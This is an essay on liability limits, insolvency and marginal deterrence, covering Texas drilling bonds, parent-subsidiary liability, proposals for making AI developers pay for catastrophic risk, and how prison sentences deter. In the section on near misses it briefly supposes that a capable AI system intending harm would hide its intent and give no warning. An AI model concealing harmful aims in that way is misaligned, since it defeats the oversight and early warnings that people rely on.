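Oil and gas wells can pollute groundwater if the owner leaves them unplugged, and in Texas a small driller could once go bankrupt and leave the state with the bill. In 2001 and 2002, the state failed to collect about two-thirds of the penalties it imposed on drillers, most often because the company had gone out of business with no assets. Boomhower (2015) found, in a chapter of the thesis *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, that the smallest firms, which together produced a fifth of output, left behind almost all the abandoned wells and committed 95 per cent of the rule violations.

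A 2001 law required every driller to post a bond, typically an insurer's promise to pay the state for any damage that a bankrupt firm left behind. The usual amount was $2 for each foot of well. Insurers charged safe firms between 1 and 2.5 per cent of the bond's value a year. They charged risky firms 15 per cent or more and could also demand collateral from them. For five average wells, a low-risk owner might pay $330 a year and a high-risk owner $2,475.

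Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and the renewal date depended on when the firm had first applied. Two similar drillers could therefore come under the new rule months apart. Boomhower used these differences in timing to separate the effect of the bonds from the effects of oil prices and everything else that changed in 2002.

About 6 per cent of producers left the industry immediately, on top of the roughly 9 per cent that would have left in a normal year. The exit rate rose by about 12 percentage points among the smallest two-fifths of firms and did not rise among the largest fifth. The firms that left had committed 42 per cent more violations per well than those that stayed. Among the smallest two-fifths, firms that stayed in business cut their oil production by 7 or 8 per cent, but their gas production did not change.

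Before the law, 7.8 per cent of departing firms abandoned unplugged wells. Afterwards the rate was 4.4 percentage points lower, or 3.2 points lower when Boomhower allowed for the existing trend. Blowouts per well being drilled fell by 44 per cent, or by 67 per cent after a similar adjustment. Most of the fall in blowouts came from firms that stayed in business, so the bonds did more than remove the worst drillers.

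The evidence on who left is stronger than the evidence on safety. Accidents are rare, so Boomhower had to compare several years before the law with several years after it, and something else could have changed in between. He found no other Texas rule that would explain the improvement, and no similar sudden drop in blowouts in neighbouring Louisiana. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), the published version of the study, adds that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. *Risky business* (2019), a summary by the American Economic Association, reports that water-protection violations fell noticeably among small drillers and did not change meaningfully among large ones. The theory predicts this pattern, since large drillers could already have paid for the damage they did.

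These bonds were small. A firm with ten wells could cover all the wells with a $25,000 bond. Even so, the change drove firms out and apparently made the others safer, which suggests that the limit on liability mattered a good deal to them. The study doesn't measure whether drillers became more inclined to choose a small spill over a large one.

### Subsidiaries, small firms and second-hand wells

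A company can partly choose the limit on what it pays. A parent company can put its dangerous operations in a subsidiary with few assets, and if the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent normally loses only what it invested.

In 1998 the US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* strengthened this protection in cases about cleaning up toxic waste. Some federal appeals courts had made it easier than others to hold parents liable, so the decision changed the law only in some parts of the country. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent relative to subsidiaries elsewhere. The evidence pointed to lower spending on pollution control rather than higher production. Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, a conference commentary on the study, reports that plants reduced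 their production-related pollution control by 15 to 17 per cent. Akey and Appel also found that the less solvent subsidiaries drove the increase in emissions, as one would expect if the parents were counting on bankruptcy.

Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for the same behaviour across the American economy in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). During the 1970s, courts became tougher on companies whose workers fell ill years after exposure to dangerous substances. A large company could avoid some of these claims by leaving the hazardous work to small firms that would be closed or insolvent by the time anyone fell ill. They compared industries with different levels of hazard and estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. Boomhower points out that hazardous industries may differ from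 safe ones in other ways that also affect the size of firms. The estimate is therefore less reliable than the Texas results, although it is consistent with them.

A company can also sell the liability. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman tracked sales of American oil and gas wells and found that low-earning wells were especially likely to be sold to firms with low revenue. After the sale, these wells produced about as much as similar wells, but their new owners were less likely to plug them.

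### How much of a catastrophe an AI company could pay for

Frontier developers are much richer than Texas drillers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists investors' early 2025 valuations of the main start-ups as about $60 billion for Anthropic, $80 billion for xAI and $300 billion for OpenAI. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each had a market value of more than $1 trillion. These values change within months, so the comparison below also includes a developer worth $1 trillion.

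Covid-19 is a useful benchmark for the size of a catastrophe. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion, roughly half of it from lost output and the rest from deaths and damage to health. The last column of the table assumes a disaster ten times as costly.

| Value of the developer | Share of a $20 billion loss it could pay | Share of a $16 trillion loss | Share of a $160 trillion loss |
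|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | All | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| $300 billion | All | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| $1 trillion | All | 6.3% | 0.6% |

A company worth $1 trillion that caused another Covid-19 would leave 94 per cent of the American cost unpaid even if it paid out its full market value, and it would pay no more for a disaster ten times worse. The actual shortfall would be larger, because victims cannot collect all of that value. Much of a start-up's value lies in its algorithms, reputation and staff. Trout notes that a Californian company's staff can leave for a competitor at any time, because the state does not enforce non-compete agreements. Investors might put in more money after a disaster, but they might also try to pull out.

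Trout nevertheless argues that insolvency is not the main thing distorting these companies' decisions. Trout thinks that racing for market share, overconfidence and the pressure to keep a start-up alive matter at least as much. Trout considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for a single company. The largest technology companies could pay that easily, and OpenAI could perhaps raise it, though several smaller developers could not. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

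That may well be right for a $20 billion accident, but the figure is based on what insurers can pay, not on how bad an accident could be. Every developer is judgment-proof at $16 trillion. Trout is also right that a company has more to lose than its balance sheet shows, because it cares about its future profits as well as its current assets. But it can lose those profits only once, so they raise the maximum penalty without making the penalty grow with the harm beyond that point.

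### Weil's proposal to charge for catastrophes in advance

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that some harms from AI could be so large that no court could make the developer pay for them, either because the developer would be bankrupt or because no working court would be left. The threat of damages therefore does little to prevent such harms.

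Weil proposed collecting damages earlier, after near misses. Suppose an AI model helps an amateur grow and release a germ that makes 200 people ill, and the evidence shows the same failure could have led to the release of a far deadlier one. The developer can afford to compensate the 200. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked, even though it didn't happen.

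The size of the award follows from the model above. Let r be the chance, when the company released the model, that it would cause a catastrophe of size H. The company could pay W towards that, so the expected harm it would never pay for is r(H − W). Let q be the chance of a near miss that ends in a court award. For the company to face the full expected harm, the punitive damages D must satisfy

qD = r(H − W), or D = r(H − W)/q.

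A developer worth $50 billion might release a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm that it could not pay for is about $100 million. If the model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a near miss, the punitive damages for the near miss should be about $5 billion.

Suppose the company could buy a $30 million safeguard that halves the chance of both events. Under ordinary liability, the safeguard would save it about $250,000 in expected losses from the catastrophe and, if the near miss does $20 million of harm, another $200,000 from that, so the company wouldn't buy it. With punitive damages, the safeguard would save an extra $50 million, so the company would buy it.

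The award also depends on how bad the disaster could have been. If the worst case were a $1 trillion disaster, the punitive damages would be about $475 million, around a tenth as much. A developer whose model risks a catastrophe ten times larger therefore faces about ten times as much in expected punitive damages, whereas the ordinary damages it pays can't rise further once it is insolvent.

The method has a ceiling of its own, because the company can't pay more than W in a near miss either. It works in full only if D is no larger than W, which means that

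q/r ≥ (H − W)/W.

In the example, the company can pay the full award only if near misses that reach a court are at least 199 times as likely as the catastrophe. They are 2,000 times as likely, so it can. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the right award would be about $500 billion, ten times what the company has. Once the award exceeds the company's assets, a more dangerous model costs it nothing extra. For human extinction, counting $10 million for each of eight billion lives gives a harm of $80 quadrillion, and near misses would have to be 1.6 million times as likely as the disaster for the company to pay in full. Even an award that is too small makes the company pay for some of the risk it created, which ordinary damages would not.

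### Objections to the proposal

American courts have never awarded damages on this basis. They normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but a developer could create a terrible risk through an honest mistake. The Supreme Court has also said that an award more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional (*State Farm v. Campbell*, 2003) and that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case (*Philip Morris v. Williams*, 2007). In the example above, the punitive damages are 250 times the compensation, and almost all of that amount concerns people who were never hurt.

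Weil accepts that this would be a large change in the law. Judges could make part of it, and state legislatures could pass a statute that allows punitive damages without malice or recklessness. Because the Supreme Court compares punitive awards with the civil penalties that legislatures have authorised for similar conduct, a statute would also reduce the constitutional problem, but not eliminate it.

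The damages are also hard to set, because they are proportional to the estimated probability of catastrophe, and nobody can measure a 1 in 100,000 chance of something that has never happened. If one expert witness puts the chance at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 10,000, the damages range from about $500 million, which would hurt a company's results for a quarter, to $50 billion, which would bankrupt it. Weil answers that any policy on catastrophic risk needs some such estimate. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model has to judge the same odds, and current law in effect sets them at zero. This is partly persuasive, since an award that is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction can still be a better incentive than none, so long as courts don't overestimate so often that companies give up worthwhile projects. But a regulator can revise a mistaken estimate the following year,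 which a court can't do once its award has bankrupted a company.

The proposal also gives developers a reason to get rid of near misses but not the danger. A developer might train a model to avoid the failures that end up in court, settle quietly with the victims, or stop looking for evidence of larger risks. Suppose a $5 million filter prevents three-quarters of the near misses in the example but none of the catastrophes. If the court still awards $5 billion, the company's expected payment falls from $100 million to $25 million.

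The formula can correct for a filter like this. The filter lowers q from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, so the award for each remaining near miss should rise to about $20 billion, which leaves the expected payment unchanged. But a court can make this correction only if it knows how many near misses the company prevented or hid. Weil's reply is to make punitive damages largest where the steps that would have prevented the near miss would also have done most to prevent the catastrophe. A developer could then avoid the heaviest awards only by taking those steps. This works better against the filter than against quiet settlements, which would need a separate duty to report incidents.

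All of this requires near misses. If a model's first serious failure is the catastrophe itself, q is zero and there is no earlier incident to sue over. Weil acknowledges this limit, which is the most serious one because a sufficiently capable system that intended harm would have reason to give no warning.

### Compulsory insurance and explicit caps

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover as their models become more dangerous. An insurer charges for the risk every year, so a developer with a dangerous model pays more even before any harm or near miss occurs. Scaling the cover to capability also keeps the cost down for companies whose models couldn't do much harm.

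Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of insurance cover, and that all American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion to pay unexpected claims. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A $20 billion policy would greatly raise the ceiling on the penalty for a small developer. But an insurer that can lose no more than $20 billion charges the same premium for a $20 billion disaster as for an equally likely $20 trillion one, so the penalty again stops rising with the harm above the policy limit.

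Insurers may still reduce the larger risks through the conditions they impose. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favours a single specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, preferably one that the developers own jointly. This insurer could inspect the developers, pay for safety research and refuse to cover reckless projects. Under Shavell's condition, it would have to be able to tell careful developers from careless ones. Nuclear insurers employ engineers who regularly inspect reactors. An AI insurer would similarly need inspectors who have access to unreleased models and understand them.

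Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, combines compulsory insurance with a cap on liability, modelled on the American law for nuclear power. Insolvency already limits what every company pays, so a cap benefits a company only if it is below what the company could pay. If a developer has $50 billion and the law caps its liability at $200 billion, the cap by itself changes nothing, but if the law also requires insurance up to the cap, the developer faces more liability than before. Trout would set the cap well above what developers could pay themselves, but doubts that raising it far beyond $200 billion would make them more careful, since they would do less instead.

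The argument holds for the incentives of a company that is already judgment-proof, but it is weaker for the richest developers. Some of them could pay more than $200 billion, so a cap at that level would reduce the most they could be made to pay. The cap would also require about ten times as much insurance as any company has managed to buy. Trout suggests that governments could cover losses that private insurers can't, as they do for terrorism and nuclear accidents.

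### Making other developers pay the excess

Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for it, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Five companies worth $300 billion each could together pay up to $1.5 trillion. That is less than a tenth of the $16 trillion benchmark, and the company that caused the disaster would lose no more than it would now.

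The extra deterrence would come from its competitors, who would each have a financial reason to watch the others, share safety methods and demand action against a reckless one. The American nuclear industry offers some support for this. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because they knew that another accident anywhere would hurt all of them. Trout's 2024 paper describes how the institute once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by taking its ignored warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator. But nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions and had little to lose by helping each other. AI developers compete directly, and each might suspect that a rival's safety complaint was really an attempt to slow it down. Their pressure would also have the same limit as everyone else's, because once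 a disaster would bankrupt the whole group, its members have no further financial reason to worry about how much worse it could get.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that the campaign group wrote for American states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage within a year. Victims could collect the whole amount from any developer that had helped build the AI model, such as the company that trained the original version or another that later modified it, but nothing from developers that had no part in it.

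The bill also covers any company with day-to-day managerial control over a developer's work. A parent company could use an AI subsidiary to avoid liability, as the owners of polluting plants did after *Bestfoods*, only if it stayed out of the subsidiary's daily management. Developers could no longer pass the liability on to their customers by contract.

These rules would make it easier for victims to win and would sometimes let them collect from more than one company. But the bill doesn't require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance, so a start-up with $1 billion would owe trillions after a pandemic but could pay only $1 billion. The bill also creates liability only for catastrophic harm that has already happened. The 200 people made mildly ill by the laboratory accident would have no claim under it, however close the accident had come to killing millions.

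## Prison sentences stop at a lifetime

Prison can deter people who have no money to pay a fine, such as a driller who might otherwise abandon a leaking well, because everyone has time to lose. It also punishes the person who made the decision. When a court fines a company, the shareholders bear the loss, and the manager who approved the dangerous plan may keep the bonus it earned.

A fine moves money from one owner to another, while a prison term takes years from the prisoner and makes the state pay for the cell. Polinsky and Shavell therefore find that a state should use prison only after it has fined offenders everything they own. If an imprisoned offender still had $50,000, the state could take it and shorten the sentence, keeping the total punishment equally unpleasant while spending less on prison. Even when nothing is left to take, prison makes sense only if the harm exceeds the offender's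 wealth and the extra deterrence justifies imprisoning those who offend anyway.

Catastrophic harm easily exceeds anyone's wealth. Prison also costs less if the law punishes only people who fail to take the care it requires, because people who comply go to prison only if a court makes a mistake.

The statute sets the first limit on a sentence, such as the 20-year maximum in the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Where judges can add together the sentences for several crimes, the total may run to centuries, but an offender can serve no more than the rest of their life. A 60-year-old executive who expects to live to 82 has 22 years to lose, so sentences of 25, 40 and 400 years are all the same punishment. For a 35-year-old executive, 40 years would still be a much heavier punishment than 25.

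### Why the later years count for less

Extra years in prison stop adding much deterrence long before a sentence covers the rest of an offender's life, because most people care less about a bad year that starts in two decades than about one that starts tomorrow. Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, analyzed deterrence when offenders discount future years in prison as an investor discounts future income.

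Let r be the yearly discount rate, and suppose that every year in prison is equally unpleasant when it comes. Counting each year at its end, a sentence of s years has the weight

d(s) = 1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + … + 1/(1 + r)^s = [1 − (1 + r)^(−s)]/r.

(Polinsky and Shavell leave the first year undiscounted. That makes every weight slightly larger and leaves the ratios between sentences unchanged.)

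| Sentence | Weight at a 5% discount rate | Weight at a 10% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 10 years | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 20 years | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| 40 years | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| Without end | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Doubling a sentence of s years increases its weight by the fraction 1/(1 + r)^s. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, going from 5 years to 10 adds 62 per cent. At 5 per cent, going from 20 years to 40 adds only 38 per cent. Even an endless sentence would weigh only as much as 20 undiscounted years at that rate, and a 20-year term already has more than three-fifths of that weight.

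At a 5 per cent discount rate, the gap between 20 years and 40 is worth 4.7 discounted years, about the same as the gap between 10 years and 20. If the lesser crime carries 20 years and the greater one 40, cutting the lesser sentence to 10 doubles the gap. Raising the greater sentence could not do that, since even an endless one would widen the gap only to 7.5. For the 60-year-old executive, a life sentence adds two years to a 20-year term, starting at age 80, and those two years are worth 0.7 today.

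Polinsky and Shavell suggest that people who commit white-collar crimes suffer mostly from going to prison at all, because the disgrace and the loss of earning power depend little on the length of the stay. This may weaken long sentences more than discounting does. In one of their examples, the first year has a weight of 200 and each later year a weight of 10, so a person with a one-half chance of a 10-year sentence faces an expected weight of 145. Lengthening the sentence by a fifth raises this to 155, while raising the chance of prison by a fifth raises it to 174. With a 5 per cent discount rate as well, doubling a 20-year sentence would add only about 15 per cent to its weight. The numbers are invented, but they show how little a legislature might gain by threatening an executive with 40 years instead of 20.

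These conclusions depend on the offender. Some people find prison harder to bear as the years pass and their families drift away. If the weight of a sentence grew with the square of its length, 40 years would be four times as bad as 20. Discount rates also vary. The criminologists whom Polinsky and Shavell cite think that criminals are unusually focused on the present, but that seems doubtful of someone who has spent 15 years building a company. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, doubling a 20-year sentence would make it 82 per cent worse. Age leaves less room for marginal deterrence, but it may strengthen absolute deterrence. A 60-year-old may dread a 10-year term more than a 35-year-old does, because it takes almost half of the 60-year-old's remaining years.

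There is little direct evidence. *The Impact of Long Sentences on Public Safety* (Przybylski, Maki and colleagues, 2022) reviewed about five decades of research, including mixed findings on three-strikes laws, and concluded that longer sentences deter violent crime modestly at best. It also noted that researchers have not rigorously compared a 10-year sentence with one of 15, 20 or 30 years, which is the comparison that matters here. The people in these studies were mostly not executives.

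### A murderer already serving life

Someone who has committed one murder and expects life in prison may have no further years to lose by committing another. In American law, this problem arose most directly with prisoners who killed. In 1958 a Nevada court sentenced Raymond Shuman to life without parole for his part in a robbery that killed a truck driver. In 1975, while he was serving that sentence, a jury convicted him of burning a fellow prisoner to death. Nevada law at the time made death the automatic sentence for a murder by anyone serving life without parole, and the state argued that no other punishment was available.

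The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sumner v. Shuman* (1987) struck down the automatic death sentence by six votes to three. The majority agreed that, for deterrence, life without parole was no different from a string of sentences longer than the prisoner could live. But it thought heavier penalties were still available. A jury could still choose death after hearing the circumstances, and the prison could move the killer to stricter custody or take away work and company. Nevada's own disciplinary code typically prescribed three to five years of segregation for killing another inmate. Justice White, dissenting, thought that a life prisoner who escaped execution would receive "essentially no punishment at all".

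White was right about the number of years, but the majority better understood what prisoners care about. A prisoner loses privileges the same week, so discounting barely reduces that penalty, whereas an extra decade on a 40-year sentence begins when the prisoner is old or dead. Parole is also possible under some sentences that look like the maximum, so a life prisoner who hopes for release has something to lose by killing. Since 1975, Nevada had paroled 17 people whose original sentences ruled parole out. Shuman's accomplice in the 1958 robbery, who by both men's accounts had fired the shot, was also on parole.

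Making the death sentence automatic would have widened the gap but distorted other comparisons between penalties. After a guard died in an Alabama prison uprising, a court gave the self-declared ringleader 31 years. Johnny Harris, who said other prisoners had forced him to take part, received an automatic death sentence because he was already serving life.

Prison discipline can't restrain a murderer who is still free and considering killing a witness, so the state has to rely on detection. A second killing leaves more evidence and draws more police, but these may or may not make up for the loss of the witness's testimony.

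### Executing people who rape children

In 1995 Louisiana made the maximum penalty for raping a child under 12 the same as for murder, by allowing the death penalty. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008) that this was unconstitutional if the child did not die and the offender did not intend death. Most of the opinion concerned proportion and national standards of decency, but the majority also used the argument that Montesquieu had made about highway robbers. By punishing rape like murder, a state "may remove a strong incentive for the rapist not to kill the victim", who is often the only witness. The National Association of Social Workers had made the same argument in a brief to the Court, accusing Louisiana of doing away with "marginal deterrence". Oxford University Press reproduces part of the brief in its online teaching material.

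The majority acknowledged that the threat of execution might also stop some people from committing the rape. Whether the law protects children then depends on how many rapes it prevents and how many it turns into murders. The justices had no figures for either, and said only that the uncertainty made the case for the death penalty weaker than it is for murder. They had more evidence that the law might reduce the chance of punishment. In one survey they cited, about 88 per cent of women and girls raped before the age of 18 had not told the authorities, and a common reason was fear of what would happen to the offender. If families are less willing to report a relative who could be executed, the expected sanction for the rape may fall even though the maximum penalty is heavier.

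Justice Alito's dissent objected that none of this bears on whether a punishment is cruel and unusual, since the Constitution protects the accused and leaves the welfare of victims to legislatures. That objection concerns who should decide and doesn't change the incentive. It is harder to answer the factual objection that offenders may well not have known of the threat, let alone compared it with the penalty for murder. Louisiana prosecutors had asked juries for death in only four child rape cases since 1995 and had obtained it in two.

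The ruling also restored less of a gap between the penalties for rape and murder than it seems to. Louisiana could again reserve death for rapists who kill and give life without parole to those who don't. But according to a study cited in the majority opinion, American courts sentence only 2.2 per cent of convicted first-degree murderers to death. Nearly all the others receive a prison sentence no heavier than the one for the rape. If killing the witness makes conviction even slightly less likely, murder may still carry the smaller expected penalty.

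Several states want the decision overturned. In 2026, Mississippi became the seventh state since 2023 to authorize the death penalty for a crime without a killing, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *At Suggestion of the Trump Administration Mississippi Enacts New Capital Sexual Battery*. If the states succeed, the two crimes could again carry the same maximum sentence.

The 2008 decision limits only the punishment of crimes against individuals. It leaves a possible death sentence for treason intact, as SCOTUSblog's *Death penalty barred for child rape* noted. A legislature might therefore try to define endangering the whole country as an offence against the state and make death the maximum penalty. This would add one step above life imprisonment, but the penalty would be the same for a disaster that killed a thousand people and one that killed a billion.

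### When no court may be left

In the cases so far, the expected sanction rises with the harm and then levels off, but it can fall when the harm is on the scale of civilization. A court can punish someone only if the court still exists, enough evidence survives to show what happened, and the offender is alive. Small disasters threaten none of these conditions, but a large enough one could kill the offender and destroy the courts, the police and the records.

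Let v(H) be the chance that the courts, the evidence and the offender all survive a disaster of size H, and let c be the chance of conviction if they do. With the sentence already at its maximum S, the expected sanction is

c × v(H) × d(S).

Once c stops rising, only v(H) still changes as the harm grows, and it falls. The table assumes a 50 per cent chance of conviction, a 40-year maximum and a 5 per cent discount rate. The survival chances are guesses chosen to show the general pattern.

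| Deaths in the disaster | Chance that courts, evidence and offender survive | Weight of the expected sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 100% | 8.6 |
| Tens of millions | 90% | 7.7 |
| Billions | 30% | 2.6 |
| Everyone | 0% | 0 |

A flat schedule is neutral between a smaller and a larger disaster, but under this one the larger disaster carries the lower expected sanction. If two plans are equally profitable, one certain to kill hundreds and the other certain to kill billions, the criminal law by itself gives the offender a reason to choose the second. To make the two expected sanctions equal, the legislature would have to cut the sentence for killing hundreds to about six years. If the larger disaster would kill everyone, its expected sanction is zero, so even legalizing the smaller one would only make the two equal.

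For a 42-year-old offender, dying in the catastrophe is at least as bad as a life sentence, and there is no one-half chance of acquittal. This gives people who believe in the danger a strong personal reason to avoid it, which lowers their gain from the worse plan in the same way as a manager's horror at mass death. But it doesn't deter them from a plan if they expect a rival to cause the same disaster anyway. The deterrent is also limited, because offenders can lose no more than their own lives, however many other people die. The downward slope is therefore most troubling for disasters that destroy the courts and leave the offender alive.

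For most of the range, larger disasters may also be easier to prosecute. A country would assign far more investigators to an accident that killed a million people than to a smaller one, so c could rise faster than v falls. Leaders can sometimes be tried even after their government collapses. After the Second World War, the Allies created a court at Nuremberg to try the leaders of a defeated state. They could do so because their own institutions had survived, but a global catastrophe might leave no outside power to hold a trial. The expected sanction probably rises with harm, levels off and then falls, but nobody knows at what level of harm it starts to fall.

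The prospect of such a disaster can also make ordinary sentences a weaker deterrent. Suppose a person discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and also sees a 5 per cent chance each year of an upheaval that would empty the prisons. Together these act roughly like a 10 per cent discount rate, which makes a 40-year sentence equivalent to about 10 undiscounted years instead of 17. The people who most expect AI to transform or destroy society within a few decades may therefore be the hardest to deter with a long prison term.

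## Evidence on whether offenders respond to differences between penalties

Most research on deterrence measures whether people offend less when a penalty rises. To test whether they respond to differences between penalties, a researcher needs a law that changed the penalty for one offence relative to another, and then has to find out whether offenders moved between the two. Legislatures seldom pass such laws, but 24 American states came close between 1993 and 1995, when they passed "three strikes and you're out" laws.

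### Three-strikes laws in California

Three-strikes laws typically impose life imprisonment, with no release for at least 25 years, for a third serious violent crime. *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws* (Marvell and Moody, 2001) reports that murderers who entered American prisons in 1992 had an average sentence of 23.5 years. A robber with two earlier convictions could therefore expect about as long a sentence as the average murderer. In California, the third crime could be any felony, including a theft, so the penalties for lesser and more serious crimes differed even less.

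*I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (Iyengar, 2008) used the criminal records of people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999 to compare people who had committed the same crimes in a different order. As Iyengar understood California's three-strikes law, a burglary followed by a theft counted as two strikes, while a theft followed by a burglary counted as one. If the difference in behavior between the two groups grew after the law took effect in 1994, the new penalties were the likely cause.

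People facing a third strike became 28 per cent less likely to reoffend within two years. Those who did reoffend were about 9 percentage points more likely to choose a violent crime, with more robbery and rape and less burglary and theft. Iyengar estimated that the law prevented about 74,000 violent crimes a year by discouraging people from offending at all, and added 21,000 by making the remaining offenders more violent. On these estimates, violent crime still fell, because the law gained more from absolute deterrence than it lost from weaker marginal deterrence.

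However, the violent share of crimes can rise without anyone switching to violence. Suppose that repeat offenders would have committed 30 violent crimes and 70 nonviolent ones. If the law prevents 23 of the nonviolent crimes and none of the violent ones, the violent share rises from 30 to 39 per cent. Iyengar acknowledged that the data could not rule this out, and about three-quarters of the fall in crime came from nonviolent offenders. But there were some signs of switching. For example, after the law changed, a larger share of rape cases also involved a burglary or theft charge, which suggests that some burglars became more willing to attack people they found at home. A laboratory experiment could separate the two explanations by letting the same people choose how much to steal under a flat penalty schedule and then a steep one, though with a few dollars at stake instead of 25 years in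 prison.

The results for people facing a second strike are harder to reconcile with switching. The law doubled every sentence for them, so a five-year gap between a nonviolent crime and a violent one became a ten-year gap. The violent share of their crimes rose by about 4 percentage points, although the wider gap should have pushed them towards the milder crime. Heavy discounting could explain this, because at a discount rate above roughly 10 per cent, the step from 10 years to 20 matters less to an offender than the step from 5 to 10. But the violent share would also rise if the law deterred thieves more than robbers.

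Iyengar also seems to have misread the law, according to *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, a research review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Only serious or violent felonies count as strikes, so a burglary and a theft leave a person with one strike, whichever came first. Some of the people Iyengar compared therefore faced the same penalties, and the 9-point estimate deserves little weight.

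### Did the laws cause murders?

Marvell and Moody tested whether three-strikes laws increase homicides, expecting that a few criminals facing a third strike would kill victims or witnesses to avoid arrest. They used data from all 50 states from 1970 to 1998 to compare the change in homicides where a law took effect with the change elsewhere, allowing for differences in age, income, unemployment and the number of people in prison. The laws were associated with 10 to 12 per cent more homicides in the short run, or about 1,400 extra deaths a year, and 23 to 29 per cent more in the long run, or about 3,300 a year.

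An increase of this size would require only a very small share of violent offenders to kill. Other violent crimes outnumber homicides by more than 150 to one, so if one violent crime in a thousand turned into a murder, homicides would rise by about 17 per cent. Marvell and Moody also found that other crimes barely changed, so a general rise in crime in the states with these laws is unlikely to explain the result. Homicides had been rising slightly faster in those states before the laws passed, but the difference roughly doubled in the year the laws took effect.

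The main difficulty is that murders changed least in California, somewhere between a 3 per cent fall and a 3 per cent rise. California had sentenced 4,468 people under its law by July 1998, while most of the other states had sentenced hardly anyone, so if fear of a third strike drove the killings, they should have increased most there. Marvell and Moody suggest that California's law may have prevented enough crime to offset the additional murders, though they found almost no such benefit across all the states. They also argue that criminals elsewhere may not have known how rarely prosecutors used the law. Iyengar found a decrease in murder among California's repeat offenders, and thought that the death penalty still gave them a reason not to kill.

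Most robbers also have a reason to spare their victims even when robbery and murder carry the same sentence. In 1997 the police solved about 66 per cent of murders but 26 per cent of the robberies they knew about, and victims reported only slightly more than half of all robberies. Killing the victim therefore usually raises the expected sanction. Marvell and Moody accept this, and their explanation depends on the exceptions being common enough to matter.

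Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis (2004), in *"Striking Out" as Crime Reduction Policy*, repeated the analysis with 188 large cities from 1980 to 2000, of which 110 were in states with three-strikes laws. Homicides rose by 10.4 per cent more in cities where a law took effect. The result was no longer statistically significant when they analysed yearly changes in the homicide rate instead of its level. An earlier version of their study found an increase of 13 to 14 per cent. These studies cover many of the same murders, so they don't independently confirm one another.

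They also estimated the five-year effect on seven crimes in each of 21 states, for a total of 147 estimates. About seven of these should be statistically significant by chance alone, but 60 were, of which 29 were decreases and 31 were increases. Crime was evidently changing in these states because of factors left out of the statistical model, and those factors may account for part of the homicide result too. Three-strikes laws may have led to some murders, but a 10 per cent increase is a lot to attribute to laws that most states almost never used.

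California's law also created a step lower down the scale, between felonies that count as strikes and those that don't. According to Kovandzic and colleagues, Shepherd studied the state's 58 counties and found that strike sentences reduced only the felonies that counted, as one would expect if people were trying to avoid a first strike. Iyengar also found that people with no strikes became 12 per cent less likely to choose a crime that would count as their first. But Zimring and co-authors, whose study Kovandzic and colleagues also discuss, found that crime fell about as much among people the law did not target as among those it did. They estimated that the law reduced all felonies by 2 per cent or less in the short term.

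### Extra years for using a gun

Many states add years to the sentence if an offender used a gun, which widens the gap between the penalties for robbery with a gun and robbery without one. Open Philanthropy reviews a study by Abrams of about 500 large police jurisdictions between the 1970s and 2002, which found that gun robberies fell by about 15 per cent within two years of such a law and 18 per cent within three. Most of these robbers would have been in prison during those years even without the added time, so the fall probably came from deterrence rather than longer imprisonment.

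Gun assaults fell by less than 2 per cent, possibly because people who get into fights plan less than robbers do. If so, a steeper penalty schedule should work better on offenders who think ahead.

The fall in gun robberies could mean that robbers left their guns at home, which would be marginal deterrence, or that they gave up robbery. Distinguishing the two would require knowing what happened to robberies without guns. The result may also be unreliable. When Open Philanthropy rebuilt the data from the original crime reports, modest changes in method led to large changes in the conclusions.

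### How states set their sentences

Most of the work of Crinò and colleagues concerns the people who set penalties, though it is sometimes taken as evidence that marginal deterrence works. They used a 2004 survey of inmates in American prisons, whose crimes dated from 1953 to 2003, and ranked the crimes by their severity under federal sentencing guidelines. The average sentence for first-degree murder was 30 times as long as the one for attempted trespassing. Sentences rose with severity 23 times as steeply in Oregon, the steepest state, as in Minnesota, the flattest.

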